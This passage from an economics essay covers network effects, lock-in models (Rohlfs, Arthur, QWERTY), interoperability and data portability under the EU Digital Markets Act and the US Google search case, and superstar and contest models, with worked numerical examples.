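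Independent suppliers would solve this problem, but they do not always appear. In *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, de Fontenay and Hogendorn (2006) modelled industries in which an input is cheapest to make on a large scale. They found that coordination failures can prevent specialised suppliers from emerging, and that established firms can sometimes exploit these failures. A supplier needs many customers to cover its fixed costs, but customers hesitate to depend on an unproven supplier. Rapidus was in roughly this position in July 2026, when James counted 60 potential customers, none of which had committed to a large order.

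A large enough buyer can respond by building its own plant. SpaceX and Tesla have committed $16.8 billion to a chip factory in Texas, and the total could reach $119 billion, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment*. The companies want to secure their own supply of computing power (Yu, 2026, *Inside Terafab*). A buyer with a tenth of their money would need partners to build such a plant.

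## Network effects and why copying the majority's choice can fail

A small telephone company could buy the same equipment as a large one, at the same cost per line, and still have a worse product, because its customers would have fewer people to call. This is a direct network effect, in which each user gains from being able to interact with the others. An indirect network effect works through a complementary product. For example, more phone owners attract more app developers, and more apps attract more owners. A market with network effects can tip, meaning that once a product passes a critical share, it comes to dominate. *Heterogeneous Applications and Platform Competition* (Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin, 2020) describes a long-standing and roughly equal split between Apple and Android in the United States, where smaller platforms such as Windows Mobile disappeared. Most other countries have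 tipped to Android.

### Critical mass

In *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (1974), Jeffrey Rohlfs defined an "equilibrium user set" as a group of subscribers that nobody inside wants to leave and nobody outside wants to join. Several such sets usually exist at the same price.

In a simple version of the model, each person has an interest between 0 and 1, spread evenly across the population, and will pay up to that number times the percentage of people who subscribe. At a price of 16, one equilibrium is that nobody subscribes, since an empty network is worth nothing. Another is that 80% subscribe, because the least interested subscriber then has an interest of 0.2 and will pay up to 0.2 × 80 = 16. A third equilibrium, at 20%, is unstable. If 19% subscribe, only about 16% of people will still pay the price, and then nobody will. If 21% subscribe, 24% will want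 to, then 33%, and so on up to 80%. The critical mass is therefore 20%. Cutting the price to 9 lowers it to 10%, so a holder that can afford to sell cheaply for a while has a better chance of getting a network started.

In Rohlfs's model, subscribers can leave whenever they like. Schmalensee (2011) points out that buyers in most later models make long-term choices, because they are buying durable goods or because switching is costly. Expectations matter more in those models. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) had buyers choose according to the network size they expect, so a product can win because buyers expected it to.

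Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry cannot get stuck on a standard that everybody dislikes if firms have identical preferences and complete information. Suppose ten firms decide in turn whether to adopt a better standard. The last will switch if the other nine have. The ninth firm knows this, so it will switch if the first eight have, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first. With incomplete information, each firm may wait because it doubts that the others would follow, a problem Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that consumers can eliminate lock-in by coordinating. But coordination helps people who want to make the same move, so it does little for a minority whose preferred standard nobody else wants.

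### Arthur's adoption model

W. Brian Arthur studied that kind of disagreement in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which became *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time, choose once and never switch. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. An adopter's payoff also depends on how many earlier adopters chose the same technology, n_A or n_B.

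| Type of adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Suppose each type's preferred technology starts with a payoff of 20 and the other with 10, and r = s = 1. At first, every R chooses A and every S chooses B, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random with each adopter. If chance puts A ahead by 11, the next S gets more from A than from B and chooses A too. From then on, everyone chooses A. On average, one technology locks in after 121 adopters. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take over, but not which one.

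The option that wins can also be the worse one. Suppose all adopters are alike, and option A gives a payoff of 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter of A, while option B gives 5 plus 2 for each earlier adopter of B. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after. Once 100 people have adopted A, the next gets 110, although 100 adoptions of B would have raised its payoff to 205. A small subsidy would not help, because B still gives only 5 to the first person who tries it.

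Arthur notes that lock-in also occurs when the two types are unequal in number. If type R makes up only 20% of adopters in the first example, the chance that A wins is about 1 in 4 million. A stronger preference for A among R-types mostly delays A's loss. If they didn't switch to B until it led by 100, they would typically switch after about 170 adopters.

This result depends on payoffs continuing to rise. Arthur found that both technologies can survive if payoffs level off. Suppose other adopters can never add more than 8 to a payoff. The 20% who are R-types prefer A by 10, so they never switch.

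### A 20% group with a perfect copy

Suppose each of 100 people values a messaging network at 10 for its features, plus 1 for every user on it. Eighty of them already use one network. The other 20 can join it or build their own with identical features and code.

| What the 20 do | Value to each of the 20 | Value to each of the 80 | The 20's share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an identical network | 30 | 90 | 7.7% |
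| Build one with features worth 50 more | 80 | 90 | 18.2% |
| Join the large network | 110 | 110 | 20% |
| Join on terms that cost each of them 40 | 70 | 110 | 13.7% |

A perfect copy gives the group well under half its proportional share, because it reproduces everything the majority built but doesn't bring over the 80 people who use it. For the group to do as well as it would by joining the majority's network, its own network would need features worth 90, nine times as much as the majority's. In the number-naming game behind Taylor's Theorem 1, the minority could not match the majority's choice because the number was secret. Here everybody knows which network is larger, so the minority can match the majority's choice by joining that network, if it admits them.

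### How value grows with users

In this example every user is worth the same amount to every other user, so the network's total value is proportional to the number of possible links between users. For n users that number is n(n − 1)/2, so the value of a large network grows roughly with the square of its size. This is Metcalfe's law. Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly objected that most links are worth very little and proposed n log n instead. That formula follows if a user's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, because the total value of each user's contacts then grows like the logarithm of n. Under Sarnoff's law, which suits broadcasting, value is proportional to the size of the audience.

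The table compares a network of 100,000 users with one of a million.

| Total value grows with | Small network's total value, compared with the large one's | Value per user, compared with the large one's |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1% | 10% |
| n log n | 8.3% | 83% |
| n | 10% | 100% |

A network a tenth the size is almost worthless under the first law and only slightly handicapped under the second.

The laws also differ on how a merger's gains are split. Under n², the 80 and the 20 gain equally in total. Under n log n, the 20 gain about 1.8 times as much as the 80, so the larger side has less reason to agree. Briscoe and his co-authors took the failure of many networks to merge as a sign that their owners did not believe in n². In reply, Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur, cites a mixed history. Separate e-mail networks vanished completely, but instant-messaging networks mostly stayed apart.

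In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, Metcalfe wrote in 2006 that nobody had evaluated Metcalfe's law numerically, and that it applied mostly to small networks approaching critical mass. In 2013 he found that it fitted Facebook's annual revenue and monthly users from 2004 to 2013 well. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2015 that n² fitted Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent better than three alternatives. *Networks Revenues and Enterprise Value Metcalfes Law Revisited* also found that n² fitted Facebook best, but that a straight line fitted Netflix best, since its subscribers have little reason to care how many others there are.

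These tests are weak evidence about small networks. Revenue doesn't measure what users gain, and a single company's history mixes the effects of size and time. If Facebook's users had increased tenfold while better advertising technology raised revenue per user tenfold, revenue would have grown in proportion to n² without any network effect. Comparing networks of different sizes at the same date would be more informative.

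### A music market run eight times

Arthur's model predicts that history would turn out differently if it were run again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this on a website where 14,341 people, many of them teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, they randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group that saw only band and song names. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, who also saw how often others in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

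The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment, but in the second the worlds listed them by popularity, which made the download counts harder to ignore. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that people in the worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the first experiment and almost a 50% chance in the second.

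Success became more unequal as a result. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second, compared with 0.19 in the second experiment's independent group. Winners also became harder to predict. In both experiments, a song's market share varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The variation was about 50% larger in the second experiment than in the first, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The best songs, as judged by the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A repeat with 2,930 mostly older people gave similar results.

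Songs can become more popular because people falsely believe they already are. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment with 12,207 participants that reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs looked popular. Most songs then moved towards their false ranking, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

These experiments tested the feedback from popularity more than network effects proper, because a song does not become more useful with each download as a telephone does with each subscriber. The feedback was also too weak to produce a single winner. Still, the experiments show that Arthur's small events can matter among real people, and that they matter more when the majority's choice is made more visible.

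### The dispute over QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known historical example of lock-in. The QWERTY layout emerged by 1873 from attempts to stop a typewriter's bars from jamming. Later machines did not have this problem, and some came with a more sensible layout that put ten letters, enough to spell over 70% of English words, in one row. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David traced this to touch typing, which people first learned on QWERTY machines. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had. Retraining a typist was expensive, but changing a keyboard was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which a switch to the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days, as evidence that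 the industry had chosen the wrong layout.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason magazine. They found that the Navy report compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 given extra training on QWERTY. It used the average of the first four tests as the starting speed for the QWERTY group only, which cut that group's measured improvement by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself. In a more careful government study in the 1950s, ten typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than a matched group that kept practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis add that early rivals to QWERTY also won speed contests, and that few people switch even now that a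 computer keyboard can be reprogrammed at almost no cost.

They are persuasive about Dvorak, since the three ergonomic studies they cite found it only about 2% to 6% better than QWERTY. But their conclusion that no rival "has offered enough advantage to warrant a change" is compatible with a mild form of lock-in, in which a new standard has to be better by more than the cost of switching.

Laboratory evidence mostly favours the sceptics. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, point out that standard theory allows a market to tip to an inferior platform, but in their experiments the better platform always won, according to a summary from HKUST (2010), Hossain's university. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform even when two could have coexisted. But when other researchers repeated the earlier design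 using Hossain's software, participants did worse if an inferior platform started with a monopoly.

The dispute is about whether markets settle on standards that are bad for users in general. Even a standard that suits most people can leave a small group worse off if that group has different needs.

### When only some users matter

Network effects are local when people care only about whether their own contacts use a network. Oren and colleagues built a critical-mass model on this assumption. Railways are a physical example. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway benefits from sharing a track gauge with the lines that connect to it. A railway on an island loses little by using its own gauge.

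Suppose everyone has 100 contacts, and a minority of 20% has its own network. If its members choose contacts at random from the whole population, each has about 20 on the minority's network and 80 on the majority's, and wants to switch. If 90 of their 100 contacts belong to the minority, they want to stay. The threshold is half of a member's contacts, whether the minority is 20% of the population or 0.02%. This is how Icelandic can remain the everyday language of a few hundred thousand people. Having a limited number of contacts is also one way to get Sarnoff's law, because a network's value to each user stops rising once all of that user's contacts have joined.

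This protection can fail gradually, starting with members whose contacts are mostly outside the group. When they leave, the remaining members have a smaller proportion of inside contacts, and some may fall below half. Trade, migration and online work can start this process by giving people more contacts outside the group.

### Joining a network and controlling it

A small group that joins the large network benefits from its size but does not necessarily gain any say over its rules. In the messaging example, joining raises the value to each of the 20 from 30 to 110. An owner could therefore impose fees or unfavourable rules that reduce this value by almost 80, and each of them would still be better off joining.

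The 20 have more power if they can threaten to leave together. If they left, they would lose 80 each, or 1,600 in total, and the other 80 people would lose 20 each, which is also 1,600. If the two sides split the gain from sharing a network equally, the 20 end up with 2,200 of the 11,000 total, exactly their proportional 20%. A single member who threatens to leave has almost no bargaining power, because each of the others would lose only 1.

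Who sets the terms also depends on how users came to share a standard. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, distinguish decentralised adoption, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or several systems at once. Under decentralised adoption, as with a language, there may be no owner who can exploit users, but the minority still has to adapt. A standards body can give small members a vote or even a veto. Followers of a leader depend on the leader's decisions. A converter lets a group keep its own system and rules, provided the larger network allows the connection or the law requires it.

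Joining can also weaken a group's position later. While the 20 still have their own network, each can go back to a value of 30. If that network closes, anyone who leaves alone gets only 11, from the features and a single user. The owner can then reduce each user's value by up to 99 before anybody would leave alone. The same applies to the original 80, so the network's owner may control the terms, rather than the majority of its users.

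## Interoperability, data portability and multihoming

Users can resist bad terms more easily if they lose less by leaving. Interoperability lets users of one product interact with users of a rival, so they benefit from the network of the whole market, not just of the product they use. Data portability lets users take their records with them, which makes switching easier. Multihoming, using several competing products at once, lets someone join a small network without giving up the large one.

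In the earlier messaging example, each person values a network at 10 plus 1 for every user they can reach. If the network of 80 connects with the otherwise identical network of 20, the value to each user rises to 110, from 90 in the larger network and 30 in the smaller. The smaller group's share of total value rises from 7.7% to its proportional 20%. A poor connection helps less: if a contact on the other network is worth only half as much, perhaps because calls don't work between networks, the smaller group's share is 14.9%.

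The large network's users gain from the connection, but its owner may not. Without the connection, the owner can charge 59 more than the small network before any user would gain by switching alone, and connecting the networks eliminates that premium. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large existing networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would raise total welfare.

To compare the remedies, suppose that a user loses the equivalent of 25 in effort and records by switching, that data portability cuts this loss to 5, and that a user loses 30 by using a second app alongside the first. The table shows how much more the small network's features must be worth to attract one user from the large network.

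| Remedy | Extra value the small network must offer |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| Data portability | 64 |
| Interoperability | 25 |
| Interoperability and data portability | 5 |
| Multihoming | 10 |

Portability alone helps little here because the main obstacle to switching is losing contacts. Multihoming helps much more because the user keeps every old contact and gains 20 new ones.

But multihoming also makes it easier for the 20 to join the large network, and they have more reason to, because they gain 80 contacts. Once they have all joined, the small network offers the other 80 people no new contacts, and the 10 in the table becomes 30. The minority also bears the whole burden of using two apps. Doganoglu and Wright (2006) concluded in *Multihoming and Compatibility* that policymakers should generally worry more, not less, about incompatible networks when users can multihome.

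### Messaging, personal data and cloud services

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates. Its messaging rules require Meta to connect WhatsApp and Messenger, free of charge, to rival services that ask. The duty first covered one-to-one messages and files, expanded to group chats two years after designation, and will include calls from September 2027. Connections must preserve end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message.

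In November 2025, Meta announced that BirdyChat and Haiket, two little-known services, would be the first to connect with WhatsApp. WhatsApp users have to opt in to exchange messages with people on these services. Signal and Threema, two better-known rivals, had declined to connect because they thought it would weaken their users' privacy. The legal right to connect has therefore had much less effect than the full connection in the example.

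Since March 2024, the DMA has required gatekeepers to give users, and any outside services they authorise, free and continuous access to the data those users have provided or generated. An AI assistant could therefore import someone's history from a gatekeeper's service, but the people that user communicates with would remain on that service.

The EU Data Act covers cloud providers of all sizes, with some exceptions for custom-built services. Since September 2025, providers have been able to require no more than two months' notice from customers who want to leave, and must normally complete the move within 30 days. They may charge customers no more than the switch costs them until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already dropped their data transfer fees for departing customers in early 2024. A customer whose software relies on one provider's special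 features still has to pay engineers to rewrite it.

### Google's search data in Europe

Search engines improve by learning which results people click. If people enter a rare query 200 times a year, an engine with 90% of searches receives it 180 times and an engine with 1% receives it twice. This matters much less for common queries, because 1% of a million searches is still 10,000.

The DMA requires Google to share anonymised data on queries, clicks and rankings with other search engines. Google's first version, which opened in March 2024, left out most of the data that small engines lack. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The data were about four and a half months old on average when they arrived. The European Commission's *Alphabet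 specification proceedings* reports that this version removed 90–100% of unique queries, excluded AI chatbots and had no meaningful uptake.

On 16 July 2026, the Commission issued a binding decision on how Google must share the data. Google must provide the kinds of data it uses to improve its own search engine, after a delay of at least seven days. It must remove names, rare terms and unusually long queries, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language. Providers of AI chatbots that offer search qualify, but they may not use the data to train general-purpose models. Each recipient gets access for up to five years and pays Google's additional costs plus a reasonable return.

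These conditions favour recipients that are already fairly large. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and two years of operation there, or, if it is less than two years old, more than €50 million in capital investment. It must also pass an independent audit before receiving data and at least once a year afterwards. A small engine pays more per user for audits and the fixed part of the price, so the remedy itself has economies of scale.

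Google must start sharing data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). In September 2026, Google appealed to the EU's General Court. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the court to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal.

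### AI assistants on Android

A second decision, also issued on 16 July, covers AI assistants on phones that run Google's Android, which about 60% of mobile users in the EU have. Google's own assistant, Gemini, can respond to a spoken command or carry out tasks in other apps, but rival assistants have mostly lacked the access to do the same. The European Commission's companion document, also titled *Alphabet specification proceedings*, lists 11 features that Google must open to rivals free of charge, on terms as good as those its own services get. Most of these changes are due by 1 August 2027.

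By 1 August 2028, a phone must also be able to listen for several assistants' wake words at once. This would make multihoming much easier, because a user could call on one assistant for travel and another for email without changing settings. Google can't require an assistant to be the phone's default before granting it access. Google has appealed against this decision too.

### The search case in the United States

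In August 2024, a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Its 2025 remedies order requires Google to give "qualified competitors", which can include AI companies, a one-time copy of part of its search index (the catalogue of web pages it draws results from), along with some data on users' behaviour. Google must also supply them with search results for up to five years while they develop their own technology. The court banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for Gemini, but allowed Google to keep paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine.

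Both sides have appealed. Google wants the monopoly verdict overturned, arguing that competition on the merits is always legal (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Enforcers want the court to uphold the verdict but stop Google from paying to be the default search engine (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They were also still disputing how to carry out the existing order, with Google complaining that enforcers wanted more than the court had intended (Law360, *Google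 Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

Defaults may matter more than data sharing. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with US desktop users. Asking Google users to choose a search engine raised the market share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. But of those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep it. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never switched back. They estimated that correcting users' beliefs and removing obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points, while sharing Google's click data with Microsoft would have a limited effect. A much smaller search engine might gain more from the data, because Bing is already large.

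### Evidence from telephones and banks

Until May 1993, an American business that changed its toll-free telephone provider lost its number. In theory, this kind of lock-in could raise or lower prices, because it gives a firm reason to overcharge existing customers but also to offer new ones a bargain. Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, compared AT&T contracts that included toll-free service with similar contracts that did not. Margins on the toll-free contracts fell relative to the others as number portability approached, so lock-in had been keeping prices up.

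Mobile customers in the United States gained the same right in November 2003. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (Park, 2011) found that within seven months, average prices had fallen by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Lyons, 2006) compared countries and found that portability lowered prices and increased switching where moving a number took no more than five days, but had no clear effect where it took longer.

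These results probably overstate how much portability would help users of a closed messaging network, because telephone companies already connected calls to one another, so customers who switched could still reach everyone. In the table, number portability corresponds to the move from 25 to 5, while portability for a closed network corresponds to the move from 84 to 64.

Number portability may benefit large firms even when customers can call across networks. In *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (2006), Shi, Chiang and Rhee studied mobile companies in Hong Kong that charged less for calls within their own network, which gave customers a reason to prefer a large network. They found that number portability could make such a market more concentrated, because it also made it easier to leave a small network for a large one.

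Open banking applies portability to financial records by letting customers share their transaction data with other companies. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Buchak, Gornall and colleagues counted 49 countries that had adopted such policies and found that venture capital funding for financial technology start-ups rose by about 50% after adoption. Some of this increase may have other causes, because countries may adopt these policies when the industry is already about to grow. British data give some support to the view that open banking contributed, since small businesses there formed new borrowing relationships with financial technology lenders. The study is better evidence that portability helps firms enter a market than that it gives them a lasting share.

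### Objections to opening networks

Google objects to both EU decisions on privacy and security grounds. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026), Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, said the data order would expose people's most personal searches without adequate anonymisation. The Commission replies that both decisions contain robust safeguards, and DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, agrees about the search data. But the Commission's method relies partly on contracts and audits to prevent recipients from identifying people, so it depends on every recipient complying. Adding recipients increases competition but also creates more targets for attackers.

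On Android, an assistant that can read the screen and act in other apps could do serious damage if it were malicious or insecure. Google may therefore set security conditions for five of the 11 features, but it may not add commercial requirements. Google and independent certifiers must assess each application within four weeks.

Companies may also invest less if they have to share what they build. The Commission responds that Google does not have to share its algorithms, and that the seven-day delay and five-year limit give recipients a reason to develop their own technology. There is some support for this view in a 1956 US antitrust settlement that forced the Bell telephone company to license its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found a lasting increase in innovation by other companies after the settlement, but none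 in telecommunications equipment, where Bell could still shut competitors out of the market. Shared search data may therefore achieve little if Google can still pay to be the default search engine.

Easier switching can also strengthen an incumbent. In Lam and Liu's (2020) model, from *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?*, people give an established company more data because they know they can take it elsewhere later, and the company uses the extra data to improve its service. Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga (2022) found in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* that more frequent chances to switch can increase the incumbent's advantage. Someone who can move next month loses little by waiting to see whether others move first, and the incumbent keeps its users if everyone waits. Interoperability weakens this second effect, because users no longer need their contacts to move with them.

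### Fixed costs after networks connect

Connecting two networks doesn't make either of them cheaper to run. Suppose each messaging network costs 800 a year to run, however many people use it. The cost per person is then 10 in the group of 80 and 40 in the group of 20. With full interoperability, each person still receives 110 in value, which leaves 100 after costs in the larger group and 70 in the smaller one. The smaller group's share of the total is 14.9%, no better than with the half-working connection when running costs were zero.

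An AI company with full access to Android still has to train a model or pay for someone else's, and a search engine with Google's click data still has to build and update its own index. Some of the new rules do reduce fixed costs. Rival assistants will be able to use the small Gemini models already installed on Android phones, and US competitors can buy Google's search results for up to five years while they build an index. But a competitor that is still too small to afford its own index after that will need another supplier.

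## Superstar markets and contests decided by rank

A slightly better product can take most of a market even when nobody cares what other buyers use. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn far more than others who are almost as good. This gap in earnings depends mainly on two conditions. Buyers must care enough about quality that two mediocre concerts do not make up for one good one, and one seller must be able to serve a large audience at little extra cost.

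Suppose the best comedian's show is worth $20 to everyone who sees it, and the second-best comedian's is worth $19. If each fills a theatre of 500 seats, they can earn $10,000 and $9,500 a night. Now suppose both can broadcast to a million people at no extra cost, and each viewer watches one show. Even if the second comedian charges almost nothing, viewers will pay up to $1 for the better show. The best comedian earns about $1 million, which is the $1 difference in value multiplied by the size of the audience, and the other earns nothing.

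Less extreme versions of the model leave something for everyone. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, has each theatre hire one performer, with the best performers going to the largest theatres. Let p be the fraction of performers who are at least as good as a given performer. If talent is p^(−α), theatre size is p^(−β) and revenue is proportional to (talent × size)^(1/γ), then the performer's income is proportional to

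p^(−(α+β)/γ)

where a lower γ means that operating on a large scale is easier. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.5, a performer at the top 0.1% mark is only 10% more talented than one at the top 10% mark. The income ratio is 11 to 1 if γ = 1, and a technology that lowers γ to 0.8 raises it to 20 to 1.

Economists disagree about how much talent matters. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) contrasts Rosen's view with his own, that stars can emerge among equally talented artists because people enjoy art more when they can discuss it with others who know it, which would make stardom a network effect. In *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, Perri (2012) argues that earnings can be concentrated without Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality may not produce large differences in earnings. Concentrated earnings are therefore weak evidence for Rosen's mechanism. Better evidence would come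 from a market that suddenly grew while the performers stayed the same.

### Television in 722 local markets

The arrival of television in the United States came close to this. Early stations mostly had to film live near their antennas, so a new station enlarged the audience for local entertainers but not for those elsewhere. An earlier draft of *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* estimated that a station nearly tripled the audiences of top entertainers. Koenig used 1940 to 1970 census data on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets to compare changes in places that gained stations with changes in places that did not.

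A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1% of all US earners, from about 4% to 8%. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The share with middling pay fell, while the share with low pay rose. Where people could receive a television signal, employment of local entertainers fell by about 13%, with a standard error of 6 points.

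Several checks suggest that stations did not simply open in places where entertainers were about to prosper anyway. In 1948, the regulator stopped issuing licences for four years after finding an error in its model of signal interference. Top incomes did not rise similarly in places that narrowly missed out on a station, or among doctors, engineers and managers in places that got one. Migration could explain at most a quarter of the effect.

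This is good causal evidence that a larger market concentrates rewards. It doesn't show that tiny differences in talent are enough to produce this concentration, because Koenig had no direct measure of talent. About 60% of the television stars of 1950 had already been in the top tenth of earners in 1940, and fewer than 5% had been in the bottom tenth, so television mostly enlarged existing leads.

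Koenig told the American Economic Association in an interview that superstar effects require special circumstances and do not arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one. Two small power stations can replace a large one, for example, but a client may not be able to replace an excellent lawyer with two mediocre ones. Economists have also applied the model to chief executives and, more loosely, to "superstar firms" that dominate their industries.

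### Pay by rank alone

Also in 1981, Edward Lazear and Rosen published a model of tournaments, in which pay depends only on rank. Suppose an employer promotes the better of two workers to a job that pays $100,000 and leaves the other on $60,000. The winner gets the same salary whether they won by 1% or 50%. In the comedians' market, by contrast, the star's income would double if the difference in quality rose from $1 to $2.

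A tournament also has an organiser who chooses the prizes. A larger gap between the prizes makes people work harder, and ranking workers is often easier than measuring each one's output exactly. An organiser who wants to protect the loser can raise the second prize. Nobody sets the prizes in a superstar market, so protecting the runner-up there requires something like a tax or a subsidy.

### How much an extra dollar improves the odds

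In lawsuits, patent races, lobbying and wars, spending more raises the chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Economists often use a formula that Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first side wins with probability

x^r/(x^r + y^r)

The contest exponent r determines how much spending matters. The odds of winning are (x/y)^r, so a side that doubles its spending doubles its odds when r = 1 and quadruples them when r = 2. The table gives the smaller side's chance of winning if both sides spend everything they have.

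| Contest exponent r | 40 against 60 | 20 against 80 | 1 against 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 33% | 9% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 31% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 23% | 1.5% | 0.0001% |
| Infinite | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Influence is proportional, on average, only when r = 1. The bottom row is an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins and even the losers pay their bids. A holder with 80 can bid just over 20 and be certain of beating a holder with 20.

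*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) interprets r as a measure of noise. If each side's performance is its spending multiplied by a random factor, r is low when luck varies a lot and high when it varies little. The paper also links r to research tournaments. Suppose money buys independent, equally promising attempts at an invention, and the best attempt wins. With 20 attempts against 80, the best is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the smaller side wins 20% of the time. If a side with four times the money could make 16 times as many attempts, r would be 2. A high r can therefore come from increasing returns as well as from a lack of luck.

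The table assumes that both sides spend everything, but a rich holder often has no reason to. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) gives formulas for r = 1 when holders can keep what they don't spend. If holders with 20 and 80 compete for a prize worth 80 to each, both spend 20 and each wins half the time. The smaller holder's chance is 32% if the prize is worth 200 and falls to 20% only when the prize is worth 500. So a difference in wealth matters most when the prize is large compared with what the holders own.

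### What is known about the exponent

There is no well-established value of r for war, advertising or research. Theorists often assume that r is at most 1, largely because higher values can leave a contest with no equilibrium in which each side chooses a definite amount to spend. That reason is technical, so the assumption is not evidence that real contests favour small holders.

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, found very little empirical research on such formulas, either for warfare or for contests in general. The main data set on individual battles covers 1600 to 1989, but most of its engagements lasted a day or less, so an exponent estimated from them might not apply to a whole war. Experts had to judge factors such as morale and leadership. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a commander who expects to lose may avoid battle or call for reinforcements.

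Massoni, Mildenberger and Pietri (2016) instead studied *EVE Online*, a game with wars between players, using records of nearly everything its 390,000 players did in January 2011. These records are far more complete than those of real wars, but players risk much less than armies do and may fight differently.

Even the form of the equation is uncertain. The economist Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that the chance of winning might depend on the difference between two sides' resources rather than their ratio. Suppose the smaller side wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.01d)), where d is the difference. With 20 against 80, its chance is 35%. If both sides grow tenfold, to 200 and 800, its chance drops to 0.2%, although it still has a fifth of the resources. Under Tullock's formula, its chance would not change. If the difference matters, a holder whose resources grow as fast as the economy can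 still lose almost all its influence.

### Concentrating on a few of many prizes

A holder that would certainly lose an all-pay auction for one prize can still win some prizes if there are many, because it can concentrate its resources. The standard model is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two players divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices, the larger force wins each battlefield, and a player's payoff is the proportion it wins (Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu, 2017, *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game*).

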